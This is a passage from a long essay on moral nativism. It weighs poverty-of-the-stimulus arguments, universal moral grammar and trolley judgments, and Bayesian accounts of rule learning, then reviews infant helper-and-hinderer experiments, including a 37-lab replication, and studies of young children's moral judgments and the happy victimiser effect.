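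Few examples are this good. The linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz concluded in 2002 that the argument still had no sound example, and *Origins of Moral Psychology* counts only one since then. Moral nativists are therefore borrowing an argument that is still controversial in linguistics.

### Two moral versions

The philosopher Susan Dwyer put forward a moral version of this argument in 1999, about the distinction between moral and conventional rules. As Prinz describes her argument, children begin to draw the distinction between the ages of two and three, though their parents don't explain it and punish breaches of both kinds of rule. Parents also differ greatly in how they raise children, yet children all over the world seem to end up with the same distinction.

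Prinz replies that children get plenty of evidence. He cites research showing that parents tend to assert their power and appeal to rights when a child breaks a moral rule, but to reason with the child and appeal to social order when the rule is conventional. Other children teach the difference too. They may laugh at a boy who wears pyjamas to school, but they will be furious with one who starts fights. A child who notices what makes people angry has much of what she needs to draw the distinction.

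This reply casts doubt on step 3, but it doesn't show that children use the evidence. The research Prinz cites concerns parents of three-year-olds, and the children Dwyer describes already draw the distinction by that age. For younger children, Prinz offers his own observations of four toddlers at a party, whose parents scolded them angrily for hurting each other but never for bad manners.

Dwyer could also ask how children generalise to new cases. A child scolded for bullying has probably never been told about embezzlement or murder with an axe. Prinz answers that adults tell children not to hurt people, which covers murder with an axe. Where adults give no such general instruction, as with many rules about rank and sex, he predicts that children will be bad at guessing what adults think. He challenges nativists to find a moral generalisation that children make correctly without enough instruction.

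An experimenter could avoid this argument about what parents say by raising a child without any moral instruction. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt did something similar with squirrels, which he raised alone and without solid objects to handle. When he gave them nuts, they went through the whole routine of digging, covering and patting, even on a hard floor. Doing this to a child would be unethical. The nearest case that Prinz discusses is Victor, a boy of about twelve who emerged from a French forest in 1799 after apparently growing up alone. Once, after Victor had done well in a lesson, his teacher, the physician Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard, dragged him towards the closet where he had been locked up in the past. Victor had always submitted to punishments he deserved, but this time he fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard took this as proof of a sense of justice. But he had by then been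 punishing Victor for stealing for a long time and, as Prinz points out, even rats can become violent when punishment replaces a reward they expect.

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, makes the argument harder to answer by claiming that children know something more complex than "don't hurt people". In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008), he criticises the assumption that children learn simple commands such as "share your toys". He argues that even young children's moral knowledge resembles a legal code, with abstract theories of crime, contract and agency, and that nobody teaches them these theories. A child who protests "I didn't mean to" is already using an excuse, and one who protests "he hit me first" is using a justification.

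### The grammar of an act

Mikhail's positive theory is universal moral grammar, which the psychologist Marc Hauser also defended. Its best-known evidence is people's judgments about two imaginary cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. *Moral dilemmas and moral rules* (Nichols and Mallon, 2006) reports that most people think it permissible to divert the trolley but not to push the stranger, although each act kills one person and saves five.

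Mikhail proposes that people unconsciously analyse an act before they judge it. They put the events in order and work out which caused which. They mark some effects as good and others as bad. Then they work out what the agent was trying to achieve, which effects were means to that end, and which were side effects the agent merely foresaw. Finally, they compare the result with prohibitions on homicide and on battery, which is touching people harmfully without their consent.

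| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| End | saving five people | saving five people |
| Means | turning the trolley | using a man's body to stop the trolley |
| Battery | a side effect | part of the means |
| Death of one person | a side effect | a side effect |

Even in the footbridge case, the stranger's death counts as a side effect, because his body would stop the trolley just as well if he survived. The agent intends the battery. The unstated rule is a version of the principle of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects of achieving a greater good but forbids them as means to it.

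Hauser and his colleagues tested this in a large internet survey published in 2007. About 85% of respondents approved of diverting the trolley, and about 12% approved of pushing the man. Most could not give a justification that accounted for their answers. They seemed to be following a rule they couldn't state, much as speakers follow rules of grammar.

Pushing someone is also more violent than throwing a switch, so the survey included two cases without any pushing. In both, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a loop that leads back to the five. In one, a large man on the loop would stop the trolley with his body. In the other, a heavy weight would stop it, and a man is standing in front of the weight. About 56% approved when the man's body was the means, and 72% when hitting him was a side effect. Mikhail predicts a difference in this direction, but it was only 16 percentage points,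 compared with 73 for the original pair. Most respondents also approved of using the man's body, which the principle forbids. The distinction between means and side effects probably explains part of people's reluctance to push the stranger, but not most of it.

A rule that people follow but can't explain also doesn't have to be innate. English speakers say "in a car" but "on a bus", and few of them could explain why. They must have learned this, because the pattern is different in other languages.

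### Principles and parameters

Morals differ between societies, so a universal moral grammar has to be able to produce different moralities. Chomsky proposed that universal grammar contains fixed principles and a small number of parameters, which work like switches. One parameter determines whether words such as "in" come before or after the noun, and a child needs to hear only a little speech to set it. Prinz describes a moral counterpart, an innate schema of the form "Don't harm *x*, unless *P*". Each society would set who counts as *x* (family, neighbours, everyone, cows) and what counts as *P* (revenge, initiation, sport).

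These blanks are not much like switches. A switch has a few positions, but societies have found an apparently open-ended list of reasons for harming people. A parameter should also settle several questions at once. For example, languages that put the verb after its object, like Japanese, usually also put their equivalent of "in" after the noun. Similarly, if there were a moral parameter, an anthropologist who knew a society's view of revenge should be able to predict its view of something that seems unrelated. The schema about harm allows no such prediction. Rex and Abrantes find little evidence that moral judgments follow the model of principles and parameters.

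### Adults as teachers

Sterelny argues that no persuasive version of the poverty argument applies to morality, because adults organise the environment in which children learn. They choose stories in which the greedy brother ends up badly, give children small responsibilities, and step in when a game turns nasty. He also objects that nativists have no plausible account of what explicit moral judgment is for. People argue a lot about right and wrong, which would be odd if an unconscious grammar produced all their moral judgments.

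In four studies with 2,085 participants, White, Schaller and colleagues found that adults were more likely to explain to a child wrongdoer why the act was wrong, and more likely to avoid an adult one (*Navigating Between Punishment, Avoidance, and Instruction*). This makes step 3 doubtful for any rule that adults can put into words. But most of Hauser's respondents could not explain their own answers, so they could hardly have explained the principle of double effect to their children. At most, they could set an example through what they blamed and excused. Sterelny's reply therefore works for such rules only if children can learn a great deal from examples.

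### Feelings in place of rules

Children may not need such subtle evidence if they have the right innate feelings. In *Norms with feeling* (2002), the philosopher Shaun Nichols proposed that drawing Dwyer's distinction takes both information about which acts people prohibit and an emotional mechanism that responds to some of those acts. A girl learns that hitting and wearing pyjamas to school are both forbidden, just as she learns other facts. Only hitting makes someone cry, which upsets her, so the rule against hitting seems to her to be more than a local one.

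If Nichols is right, a prohibition on something disgusting should also seem more than conventional, even if the act hurts nobody. He found that people distinguish disgusting acts, such as spitting at the table, from ordinary breaches of convention in the same ways they distinguish moral violations. Dwyer's distinction may therefore need only innate feelings and a learned list of prohibitions, which would not count as moral nativism. The result also casts doubt on the distinction itself. Most people would call spitting at the table bad manners, so the usual questions may identify rules backed by strong feelings, whether or not those rules are moral.

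Feelings explain the trolley cases less well. Nichols and Mallon rewrote the cases to remove most of their emotional force, replacing the dead bystanders with broken teacups, and people still judged the two cases differently. In another experiment, people distinguished between whether an act broke a moral rule and whether it was wrong all things considered. So people seem to have rules that separate kinds of action more finely than their feelings do, and Nichols needed to explain how people learn these rules.

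### Learning from what adults don't say

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues used Bayesian statistics, which describes how a rational learner should revise her beliefs in light of evidence, to explain how children could learn moral rules from the evidence they get. They relied on the size principle, which psychologists already used to explain how children learn words. When several hypotheses fit the evidence, the principle favours the one that covers the fewest possibilities.

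Suppose a girl at nursery is trying to work out a rule about toys. A narrow rule would forbid four ways of breaking them: throwing, hitting, bending and stamping on them. A wide rule would forbid those four and four ways of letting them break, such as leaving them in the rain. She hears the teacher scold five children, each for one of the first four acts. If each scolding is a random sample of what the rule forbids, every example had a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the wide one. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by

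(1/4)⁵ ÷ (1/8)⁵ = 2⁵ = 32 to 1.

If she thought the two rules equally likely beforehand, she should now give the narrow one a probability of 32/33, or about 97%.

| Examples, all of breaking | Odds for the narrow rule | Probability from equal priors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

The child has learned that the rule forbids breaking toys but not letting them break, although nobody told her so. If the rule forbade both, she would have expected to hear somebody scolded for leaving a toy in the rain. One such scolding would show her that the rule isn't limited to breaking toys.

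The same reasoning can produce a rule against harming people as a means. The harms that people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so a child who hears adults condemn only intended harms should infer the narrower rule. Nichols developed this theory in his book *Rational Rules*. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) mentions recorded conversations suggesting that adults mostly tell children what to do and not do, and seldom what not to allow. If so, children could learn a distinction that neither they nor their parents can state.

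This works only if the scoldings are a fair sample of what the rule forbids. A teacher may scold children for throwing toys simply because throwing is easy to notice. Then five scoldings for acts would be just as likely under the wide rule, and the odds would remain 1 to 1 however many the girl heard. May also points out that people often wrong each other by failing to act, as when they leave debts unpaid or forget birthdays. According to the theory, children can learn wide rules that cover such failures, but only if adults supply examples of forbidden omissions.

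Nichols also offers a statistical explanation of Dwyer's distinction, one that doesn't depend on feelings. In an example that May relates, a child in Australia learns that July is a winter month, then hears people in films call it summer. She can conclude that both are right, each relative to a hemisphere. Likewise, a child who finds that people disagree about marrying cousins can treat the rule against it as local, while general agreement about stealing suggests a rule that holds everywhere.

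### What the experiments show about learning

To test the theory, Nichols and his colleagues taught people new rules by giving them examples of violations. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, people who had seen examples of someone causing an outcome extended the rule to other acts with other outcomes, but not to failures to prevent an outcome.

Participants reached this conclusion too quickly for the size principle alone to explain it. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that a single example was enough in the earlier study, but with the numbers above, one example gives odds of only 2 to 1. The participants must have expected from the start that a rule would concern acts and not omissions.

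A nativist can say that this expectation is innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it by forming what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an overhypothesis. If you take marbles from several bags and find that each bag contains only one colour, then when you draw a blue marble from a new bag, you will expect the rest to be blue. Similarly, someone who has learned a hundred rules, nearly all about acts, will expect the next rule to be about acts. Adults have had plenty of time to form this expectation, so experiments with adults cannot show whether it was there at birth. *Rational learners and parochial norms*, which tests how people infer which groups a rule applies to, included 120 children as well as 480 adults, but the children were between five and eight, and Dwyer's argument is about children of two or three.

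Another nativist objection is that the statistical theory presupposes a learner who already has the concepts of an agent, a cause, an intention and a wrong, as well as a list of candidate rules. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims that children learn everything. But people use the first three concepts to understand all sorts of behaviour, so moral nativism gains little if they are innate. Only the concept of a wrong looks specifically moral, and neither the size principle nor overhypotheses explain where it comes from. Nativists can also say that a rule about breaking toys is far simpler than the rules of self-defence, provocation and negligence that Mikhail has in mind. Nobody has shown whether children could learn all of those from the examples they get, and the poverty argument requires showing that they couldn't.

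Rex and Abrantes think a weaker form of nativism survives, because children learn moral rules so easily that it suggests the brain is somehow prepared for them. Children can indeed learn norms very easily. Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, found that three-year-olds who had watched an adult do something once could conclude that it ought to be done that way, even when the adult gave no sign of a norm. The children also objected when someone else did it differently.

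But the actions had nothing to do with harm or fairness. If children infer a norm from almost any action they see, they may be prepared to learn norms in general, as Chudek and Henrich suggest, rather than moral norms in particular. Evidence for a specifically moral predisposition would have to show that children learn a rule against taking toys faster than an equally well-taught rule against whistling.

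### Learning whose interests count

Moral learning also involves deciding how much different people matter. Some societies regard giving a job to one's brother as corruption, and others as a duty. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a computer model of how a child might learn her own society's view. Each person in the model gives a weight to each of six principles, which concern oneself, one's kin, one's group, all people, those with whom one exchanges favours, and members of a wider cooperative community. The value a person places on somebody else is the sum of the weights of the principles that apply to their relationship, plus any special attachment.

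Suppose a woman gives a weight of 0.4 to kin, 0.3 to her group and 0.1 to all people. Her brother falls under all three principles, so his weights add up to 0.8, while a foreigner gets 0.1. Other things being equal, she would rather give her brother one loaf of bread than give the foreigner seven. A child who works out the weights can predict how the woman will treat people the child has never met.

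This makes the learning problem much smaller. In the simulated society of 20 people, there are 380 facts about how much one person values another, but only 120 weights to learn. The simulated learner also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so it can use what it learns about one member to estimate the others' weights. It saw mostly the choices of its own family and group, and soon estimated their weights well, but remained unsure about outsiders. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested it after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observed choices, and 2,000 is not sparse evidence. No children took part, so the simulations show only that such learning is possible.

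The model is itself partly nativist. It treats an inclination to give other people's welfare some weight as part of a universal human core that nobody has to learn, an assumption even Prinz could accept.

Unlike the size principle, the model also describes how a learner adopts values as her own. In one process, she adjusts her weights to resemble those of the people she values, starting with a parent she is attached to. In the other, she adjusts them to fit her feelings about particular people. A father who regards gay people as outsiders may give more weight to people in general after discovering that his own child is gay. Hatred can instead narrow the range of people who count.

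The equation for the first process bears on psychopathy. The learner tries to minimise the differences between her own weights and other people's, with each difference multiplied by how much she values that person. If she is attached to nobody and gives weight only to herself, every difference is multiplied by zero, and she has no reason to adopt anybody's values. She can still infer other people's weights as accurately as any other learner. She would be like Ben, who regards the norm about found wallets as other people's rule.

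Neither universal moral grammar nor the size principle explains what would motivate Ben to return the wallet, because both concern only what a rule permits and forbids. In *Rational Rules*, Nichols tries to fill this gap by arguing that a basic way of representing a rule automatically motivates people to follow it, because people are built to follow rules in general. This claim doesn't follow from his account of how people learn rules. If the claim is true, Ben should feel at least slightly motivated to return the wallet, unless he represents the rule only as a fact about what other people demand.

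## Experiments with infants

Children begin to tell moral rules from conventional ones at the age of two or three, after adults have long been praising and scolding them. Psychologists study infants to find out what children start with before this training. An infant too young to talk can't say that an act is wrong, so researchers have to infer what it thinks from where it looks and what it reaches for.

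### The hill experiment

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, presented six- and ten-month-olds with a puppet show using wooden shapes with large eyes. A red circle, the climber, tried twice to get up a steep hill and fell back each time. On the third try, either one shape (the helper) bumped it up the hill or another (the hinderer) bumped it down. The infants watched both versions repeatedly until they began to lose interest. An experimenter then offered them the helper and the hinderer and noted which one each infant reached for.

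All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. If the infants had been choosing at random, 26 or more of the 28 would have reached for the helper in about one in 660,000 experiments.

To check whether the infants simply liked things that push upwards, Hamlin and her colleagues showed other infants the same pushes, but replaced the climber with an object that had no eyes and never moved by itself. These infants had no reliable preference between the shape that pushed up and the one that pushed down. In a third experiment, the researchers added a shape that neither helped nor hindered. Seven of eight infants at each age preferred the helper to this neutral shape, and seven of eight preferred the neutral shape to the hinderer. So the infants seemed both to like helpers and to dislike hinderers.

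In a passage that the science journalist Jason Goldman quotes, the three psychologists argue that these choices share a crucial component with real moral judgments. The infants were judging as unaffected third parties, since neither shape had done anything to them. Hamlin (2013), in *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers*, went further and argued for an innate moral core that would stay essentially intact throughout life and limit how later experience could shape a person's morality.

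### From liking helpers to condemning hinderers

An infant can prefer helpers without judging that hindering is wrong, just as a boy may prefer the uncle who brings presents without thinking that his other uncles have done anything wrong. The 2007 paper points out that all social animals benefit from telling individuals who may help them from those who may harm them. If Baumard and his co-authors are right that people evolved to choose good partners, infants should like helpers whether or not they have any idea of right and wrong.

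In another study, published in 2013, Hamlin and her colleagues reported that infants preferred characters who harmed individuals unlike the infants themselves. This preference is easier to explain if infants are looking for allies than if they think harming others is wrong. It doesn't prove that infants lack moral judgment, since adults also make exceptions when the victims are outsiders.

The hill experiment also could not show that infants' preference for the helper is innate. By six months, an infant has been fed, lifted and comforted by adults thousands of times, and could have learned from this that good things follow when one individual helps another.

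In the original show, the climber bounced when it reached the top, and Scarf and colleagues argued that infants merely liked whichever character they associated with the bouncing. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) tested the two explanations by varying whether the climber bounced and whether it looked towards the top of the hill. She concluded that the infants' preference depended on the climber's gaze. Presumably, infants could tell that the climber wanted to reach the top only if it was looking there.

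### The replication in 37 laboratories

Other laboratories had trouble repeating Hamlin's results. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to repeat a related experiment, in which a puppet helps or hinders another that is trying to open a box. In the original experiment, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Neither attempt reproduced this preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment using animated videos, with detailed advice from Hamlin. Only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

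These studies were small, and small studies can easily miss a real effect. ManyBabies, a consortium that developmental psychologists founded in 2015, addresses this problem by having many laboratories run the same experiment. Its fourth project, ManyBabies 4, repeated the hill experiment, and Hamlin took part. The researchers committed in advance to their methods and analyses, and used videos so that every infant would see the same show. They modelled the videos on Hamlin's 2015 study, so a badly designed climber is unlikely to explain what they found.

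*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months, 567 of whom were included in the analysis. Of those who saw the social version, 49.34% (187 of 379) chose the helper. The other infants saw the characters push an inanimate object, and 55.85% of them (105 of 188) chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other. The journal published a correction to the paper later in 2025.

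Lucca and colleagues conclude that infants' preference for helpers in the hill experiment is weaker than earlier estimates, absent, or slower to develop. With 379 infants, the 95% confidence interval for the share choosing the helper runs from roughly 44% to 54%. That rules out anything like the 93% reported in 2007, and even a true figure of 60% would be very surprising. A preference of 52 or 53% could still exist, but an innate moral core that affected so few choices would be weak. The infants in Schlingloff and colleagues' study were 14 to 16 months old and still chose at random, which counts somewhat against slower development. But with 32 infants, that result is compatible with anything from about a third to two thirds choosing the helper.

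### Replies to the replication

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom used live puppets, while ManyBabies used videos, which infants may find harder to follow or care less about. This difference could explain why ManyBabies did not find the preference, but Salvadori and colleagues did not find it with live puppets either.

Infants also seem to distinguish helpers from hinderers on video. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, tested infants at home over video calls. The infants watched recordings in which a toy bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit always gave it back while another always ran off with it. The two rabbits then appeared side by side for 30 seconds while a recorded voice asked "Who do you like?" Of 24 infants, 22 looked longer at the helper, for an average of 10.1 seconds against 6.6 for the hinderer.

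| Study | Age in months | Scene | Presentation | Measure | Preferred the helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom | 6 and 10 | hill | live | reaching | 26 of 28 |
| Salvadori and colleagues | 9 | box | live | reaching | no reliable preference |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | 14 to 16 | hill | video | reaching | 16 of 32 |
| Lucca and colleagues | 5.5 to 10.5 | hill | video | reaching | 187 of 379 |
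| Woo and colleagues | 11 | ball | video | looking | 22 of 24 |

Woo and colleagues suggest several reasons why they succeeded where ManyBabies 4 failed. An earlier meta-analysis had found larger effects with the ball than with the hill. Looking may also be a more sensitive measure than reaching, since an infant reaches only once but can divide its attention over half a minute. ManyBabies 4 also took place soon after the COVID-19 lockdowns, when infants who had met few strangers may have been too wary of the experimenter to choose normally.

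Researchers could test most of these explanations directly by randomly assigning infants to a live or filmed show, or to the hill or the ball, and by recording both looking and reaching in the same infants. The pandemic explanation is harder to check because nobody can test those infants again. But if the pandemic was the cause, infants born later should show the preference when they watch the same videos. Members of the consortium, including Hamlin, say in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) that it is difficult to tell whether the phenomenon, the method or something like the pandemic was responsible.

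Another reply is that many earlier experiments found the preference. Woo and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis and a 2026 update, and say that the overall preference for helpful characters is robust even when the failures are counted. The 2018 analysis can't have counted ManyBabies 4, so this claim depends on the update, which is a preprint. Laboratories that find nothing are also less likely to publish, which makes the average of published results too high. The ManyBabies result is free of this problem because the researchers had committed themselves in advance. It seems reasonable to give more weight to 379 infants in one planned study than to the same number spread over a dozen small ones.

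Longer looking is also harder to interpret than reaching. McMillan and colleagues note that longer looking can reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that the tasks rarely show which. An infant might keep looking at the rabbit that gave the ball back in the hope of seeing the game again.

Woo and colleagues' other two experiments suggest that any preference the infants had between the rabbits was easily disrupted. In these, one rabbit behaved in the same way on all five occasions, and the other did the opposite on four of the five. An adult would easily prefer a rabbit that helped four times to one that never helped. When the second rabbit's one exception came last, 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, and only one of the three analyses found a significant preference. When the exception came first, 35 of 69 did, and no analysis found a preference. The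 infants may have lost track of which rabbit did what. Even so, most people whom infants know are sometimes helpful and sometimes not, so a preference that works only when others are perfectly consistent would be of little use to them outside the laboratory.

### Newborns and punishment

Geraci and colleagues (2025), again including Hamlin, tested about 90 newborns around five days old. The newborns looked longer at scenes in which one shape helped another than at scenes in which it hindered, but showed no such preference in versions without social interaction. Five days leave very little time for learning, so this study is much stronger evidence than the hill experiment that something is innate.

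It is less clear what that something is. The newborns watched whole scenes and did not choose between characters, so they may have found one kind of movement between two shapes more interesting than another. An inborn preference for looking at certain things need not be moral, as with the tendency to look at faces, which people are also born with.

Kanakogi and colleagues (2022) tested whether infants punish. They gave eight-month-olds control of a video through an eye tracker, which detects where a person is looking. When an infant looked at one of two characters, a stone fell and crushed it. The infants then watched one character attack the other. Afterwards, they looked at the aggressor more often than before, which brought the stone down on it. The study included 120 infants across five experiments, three of them controls for other explanations, such as that aggressors merely attract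 attention.

If the infants meant to crush the aggressor, they were doing more than preferring nice characters. Hamlin's definition of a moral sense requires seeing bad individuals as deserving punishment, which infants don't show by reaching for a helper or looking at one. But an infant could also want to hurt an aggressor out of fear or anger, without thinking that the aggressor deserves it. The samples are also about as small as those that produced the hill result. Many laboratories should repeat the experiment, as they did the hill experiment, before anyone relies heavily on the finding.

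### Which kind of nativism the findings support

These experiments give little support to the strongest version of moral nativism, which holds that evolution supplied moral principles themselves. Infants with a principle against hindering would sort acts into permitted and forbidden. The experiments could not have shown that infants do this, even if every laboratory had obtained Hamlin's original results.

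The more modest version is about how readily people learn different rules, but these experiments measure what infants already prefer. A planned follow-up by ManyBabies comes closer to testing it, by examining whether parents' moral and cultural values explain why some infants prefer helpers and others don't. If they do, infants may be learning the preference at home, though genes they share with their parents could also explain the link.

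The experiments could support the claim that infants have feelings about how individuals treat one another, and the newborn study gives some reason to think that these feelings begin as special attention to friendly behaviour. Prinz could accept all of this, since he denies only that such feelings amount to morality.

An infant with such feelings would be the reverse of Ben, who can apply a norm without caring about it. The infant would be moved by how others behave before it had any norm to apply. Present methods are poorly suited to testing whether infants who lack these feelings are more likely to become callous children. McMillan and colleagues warn that many infant measures have low test-retest reliability, meaning that the same infant may respond quite differently on another day. Such a task can detect a preference in a group of infants and still reveal very little about any one of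 them.

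## Experiments and long-term studies with children

Once children can talk, researchers can ask them which acts are wrong and why. Most four-year-olds give sensible answers, yet they expect thieves to be happy, and they keep most of their stickers when they could share them. They may not care about the rules they know, or there may be a simpler explanation.

### What young children know about rules

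The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that children under about six understand "wrong" to mean little more than "what adults punish". His student Elliot Turiel suspected they understood more, and in the 1970s he devised an interview to test this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the interview. A child hears a story in which, for instance, a boy pushes another child off a swing. The interviewer asks whether this was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, whether it would be wrong in another school or country, and why.

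Children typically say that pushing is wrong everywhere, whatever the teacher says, because it hurts, but that calling the teacher by her first name is wrong only where a rule forbids it. Turiel, Judith Smetana and others interviewed children of many nationalities and religions, and most distinguished moral rules from conventional ones by their fourth birthday. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts more than 100 such studies and puts the age at three. Children also act on the distinction. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* mentions an experiment in which three-year-olds protested when a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule, but not when it tried to opt out of a conventional one.

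Kohlberg's view can't easily explain this, because a child who thought "wrong" meant "what adults punish" would have no reason to condemn hitting after the teacher had allowed it. Still, a child like Ben could pass the interview without caring about the rules.

Some four-year-olds may not distinguish harms from breaches of convention as securely as the reviews suggest. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) asked 30 American four-year-olds whether bad acts would be okay if the teacher said so. The children answered "not okay" 70% of the time about harms such as hitting, and 64% of the time about breaches of convention such as wearing pyjamas to school. That difference could easily have arisen by chance, and an earlier study had produced the same result. The researchers asked only about acts that a child had already called bad, so some children may have stuck to their first answer.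 The children did rate the harms as more serious.

Yucel and colleagues also found that four-year-olds judged taking more chalk than another child to be no worse than breaking a convention, even when both children had helped equally to carry the chalk outside. Baumard and his co-authors, who think that people have an innate sense of fairness, would have to say that it develops later or that children don't care enough about chalk to judge unequal shares more harshly.

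### Harms outside the schoolyard

Nearly all the harms in these interviews are things children do to each other. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) pointed out that researchers had used schoolyard examples even with imprisoned murderers. They surveyed 1,635 adults online to see whether people give the same answers about other harms.

Each participant read two versions of a scenario. In one scenario, a teacher spanks a boy who keeps hitting other children. The law and her principal forbid spanking in one version and allow it in the other. The table shows the percentage of people who said each act was OK.

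| Act | When not prohibited | When prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in training | 58 | 9 |
| Hitting | 52 | 14 |
| Spanking a pupil | 44 | 5 |
| Whipping a sailor | 22 | 6 |
| Abusing prisoners | 15 | 1 |
| Pulling hair | 14 | 4 |

According to Turiel's theory, people will condemn harmful acts whatever an authority says, but many people in this study changed their minds. Many also thought it was acceptable for an officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago, but not in 2004.

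These figures are weaker evidence against Turiel than they look. In four of the six scenarios, most people still condemned the act when nobody had prohibited it. A teacher who spanks a pupil against orders is also disobeying her principal, and someone who sees nothing wrong with spanking may still object to the disobedience. People who accept rough treatment of commandos may think it prepares the commandos for capture. If so, they are weighing the harm against a benefit rather than treating cruelty as a matter of convention.

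Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza criticised the argument, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*. Other research supports the basic observation. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* reports that people in both Los Angeles and Seoul judged harms less wrong when they happened far away or long ago, or when authorities consented to them. Someone can evidently make moral judgments about harm without answering in Turiel's pattern, so failing the interview is weak evidence that a person lacks moral understanding.

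People may also give the "moral" answers about acts that harm nobody. In studies by Berniūnas and colleagues, which asked about harm directly, participants gave these answers about many acts they considered harmless. Nichols's earlier finding about disgusting acts is weaker evidence because he had not asked whether anyone suffered. When Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated his experiment about a dinner guest who spits in his own glass, 71% of participants said that the act had a bad effect on the other guests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more careful research is needed before anyone can say whether Turiel's definition of morality applies across cultures.

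### The happy victimiser

Four-year-olds who know that stealing is wrong often expect a thief to feel happy. Psychologists call this the happy victimiser phenomenon. Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian published the first systematic study of it in 1988, and *Happy Victimizing in Emerging Adulthood* (Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko, 2020) describes how its three experiments worked.

In the first experiment, children aged four, six and eight heard about a child who was thinking of taking another child's sweets while the owner was away. To check that the listeners knew the rule, the experimenter asked whether the child was allowed to take them. In one version of the story, the child then took the sweets, and the experimenter asked how the child felt. *Moral Emotions and Moral Motivation Beyond Childhood* (Nunner-Winkler and Sodian, 2020) reports that 74% of four-year-olds, 40% of six-year-olds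 and 10% of eight-year-olds expected the wrongdoer to feel good. Later work has confirmed the trend. *The development of moral emotions and the happy victimizer phenomenon* (Krettenauer, Malti and Sokol, 2008) concludes that children don't typically associate guilt, sadness or remorse with wrongdoing before the age of six or seven.

The younger children expected a bystander in a story who saw someone get hurt to feel sorry for the victim. But they seemed to work out the wrongdoer's feelings entirely from whether he had got what he wanted.

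Nunner-Winkler and Sodian originally took the children's answers as a sign that they lacked moral motivation. Jansma et al. (2018), in *Assessment of Anticipated Emotions in Moral Transgressions*, explain this reasoning. The thief has broken a rule but also has the sweets, and a child who says the thief is happy is treating the sweets as more important. On this interpretation, most four-year-olds know the rule against stealing but, like Ben and Carl, feel little or no pull to obey it.

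One of several other explanations is that a four-year-old may have to choose between a happy thief and a sad one, because children don't usually understand mixed feelings until about the age of eight. When Arsenio and Kramer pressed four-year-olds to say whether the wrongdoer felt anything else, most still mentioned only good feelings. This result doesn't rule out the explanation, because prompting can't help a child who has no idea that someone could feel both.

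Krettenauer and colleagues suggest that young children don't yet see the thief as choosing between his desire and the rule. In support of this, Sokol found that children who understood that two people can reasonably interpret the same thing differently were much less likely to describe happy victimisers. Self-control may also contribute. Gummerum and colleagues (2016) found that the pattern was related to children's ability to inhibit a response and to imagine how things might have gone differently, although these abilities did not fully explain it.

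Children might also think worse of the thief than of themselves. When Keller and colleagues (2003) asked children how they would feel if they had done the deed, the children expected to feel bad more often than they expected someone else to. Still, more than half of the five- and six-year-olds expected to feel good. In *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, children called various transgressions "not okay" in 99% of their answers, but expected to feel good about committing them in 42%.

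All these studies asked children to predict feelings rather than measuring what the children themselves felt. Two-year-olds already show guilt, and it affects how helpful they are, so children feel guilty years before they expect a thief to. Adults can make the opposite mistake. Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko cite research in which people predicted that cheating would make them feel guilty and worse, but those who cheated felt better, so the four-year-olds may have been right that the thief would feel happy. A prediction of happiness is therefore poor evidence that a child lacks moral motivation, particularly when it is about somebody else.

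### Following children into adulthood

Most four-year-olds expect a thief to feel happy, so this expectation is not by itself an early sign of psychopathy. It could still matter if the children who keep expecting this as they get older, or who expect it most strongly, grow up to behave worse, but the evidence for this is mixed.

Nunner-Winkler followed participants in LOGIC, a German study that began with 200 children aged three and four. At 18 and again at 23, participants said what they would do and how they would feel in four situations, including one about keeping a lost item. She rated their moral motivation from their reasons, their expected feelings and how firmly they expressed themselves.

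| Age | Participants | Low moral motivation | High moral motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 172 | 25.6% | 40.3% |
| 23 | 153 | 18.3% | 47.1% |

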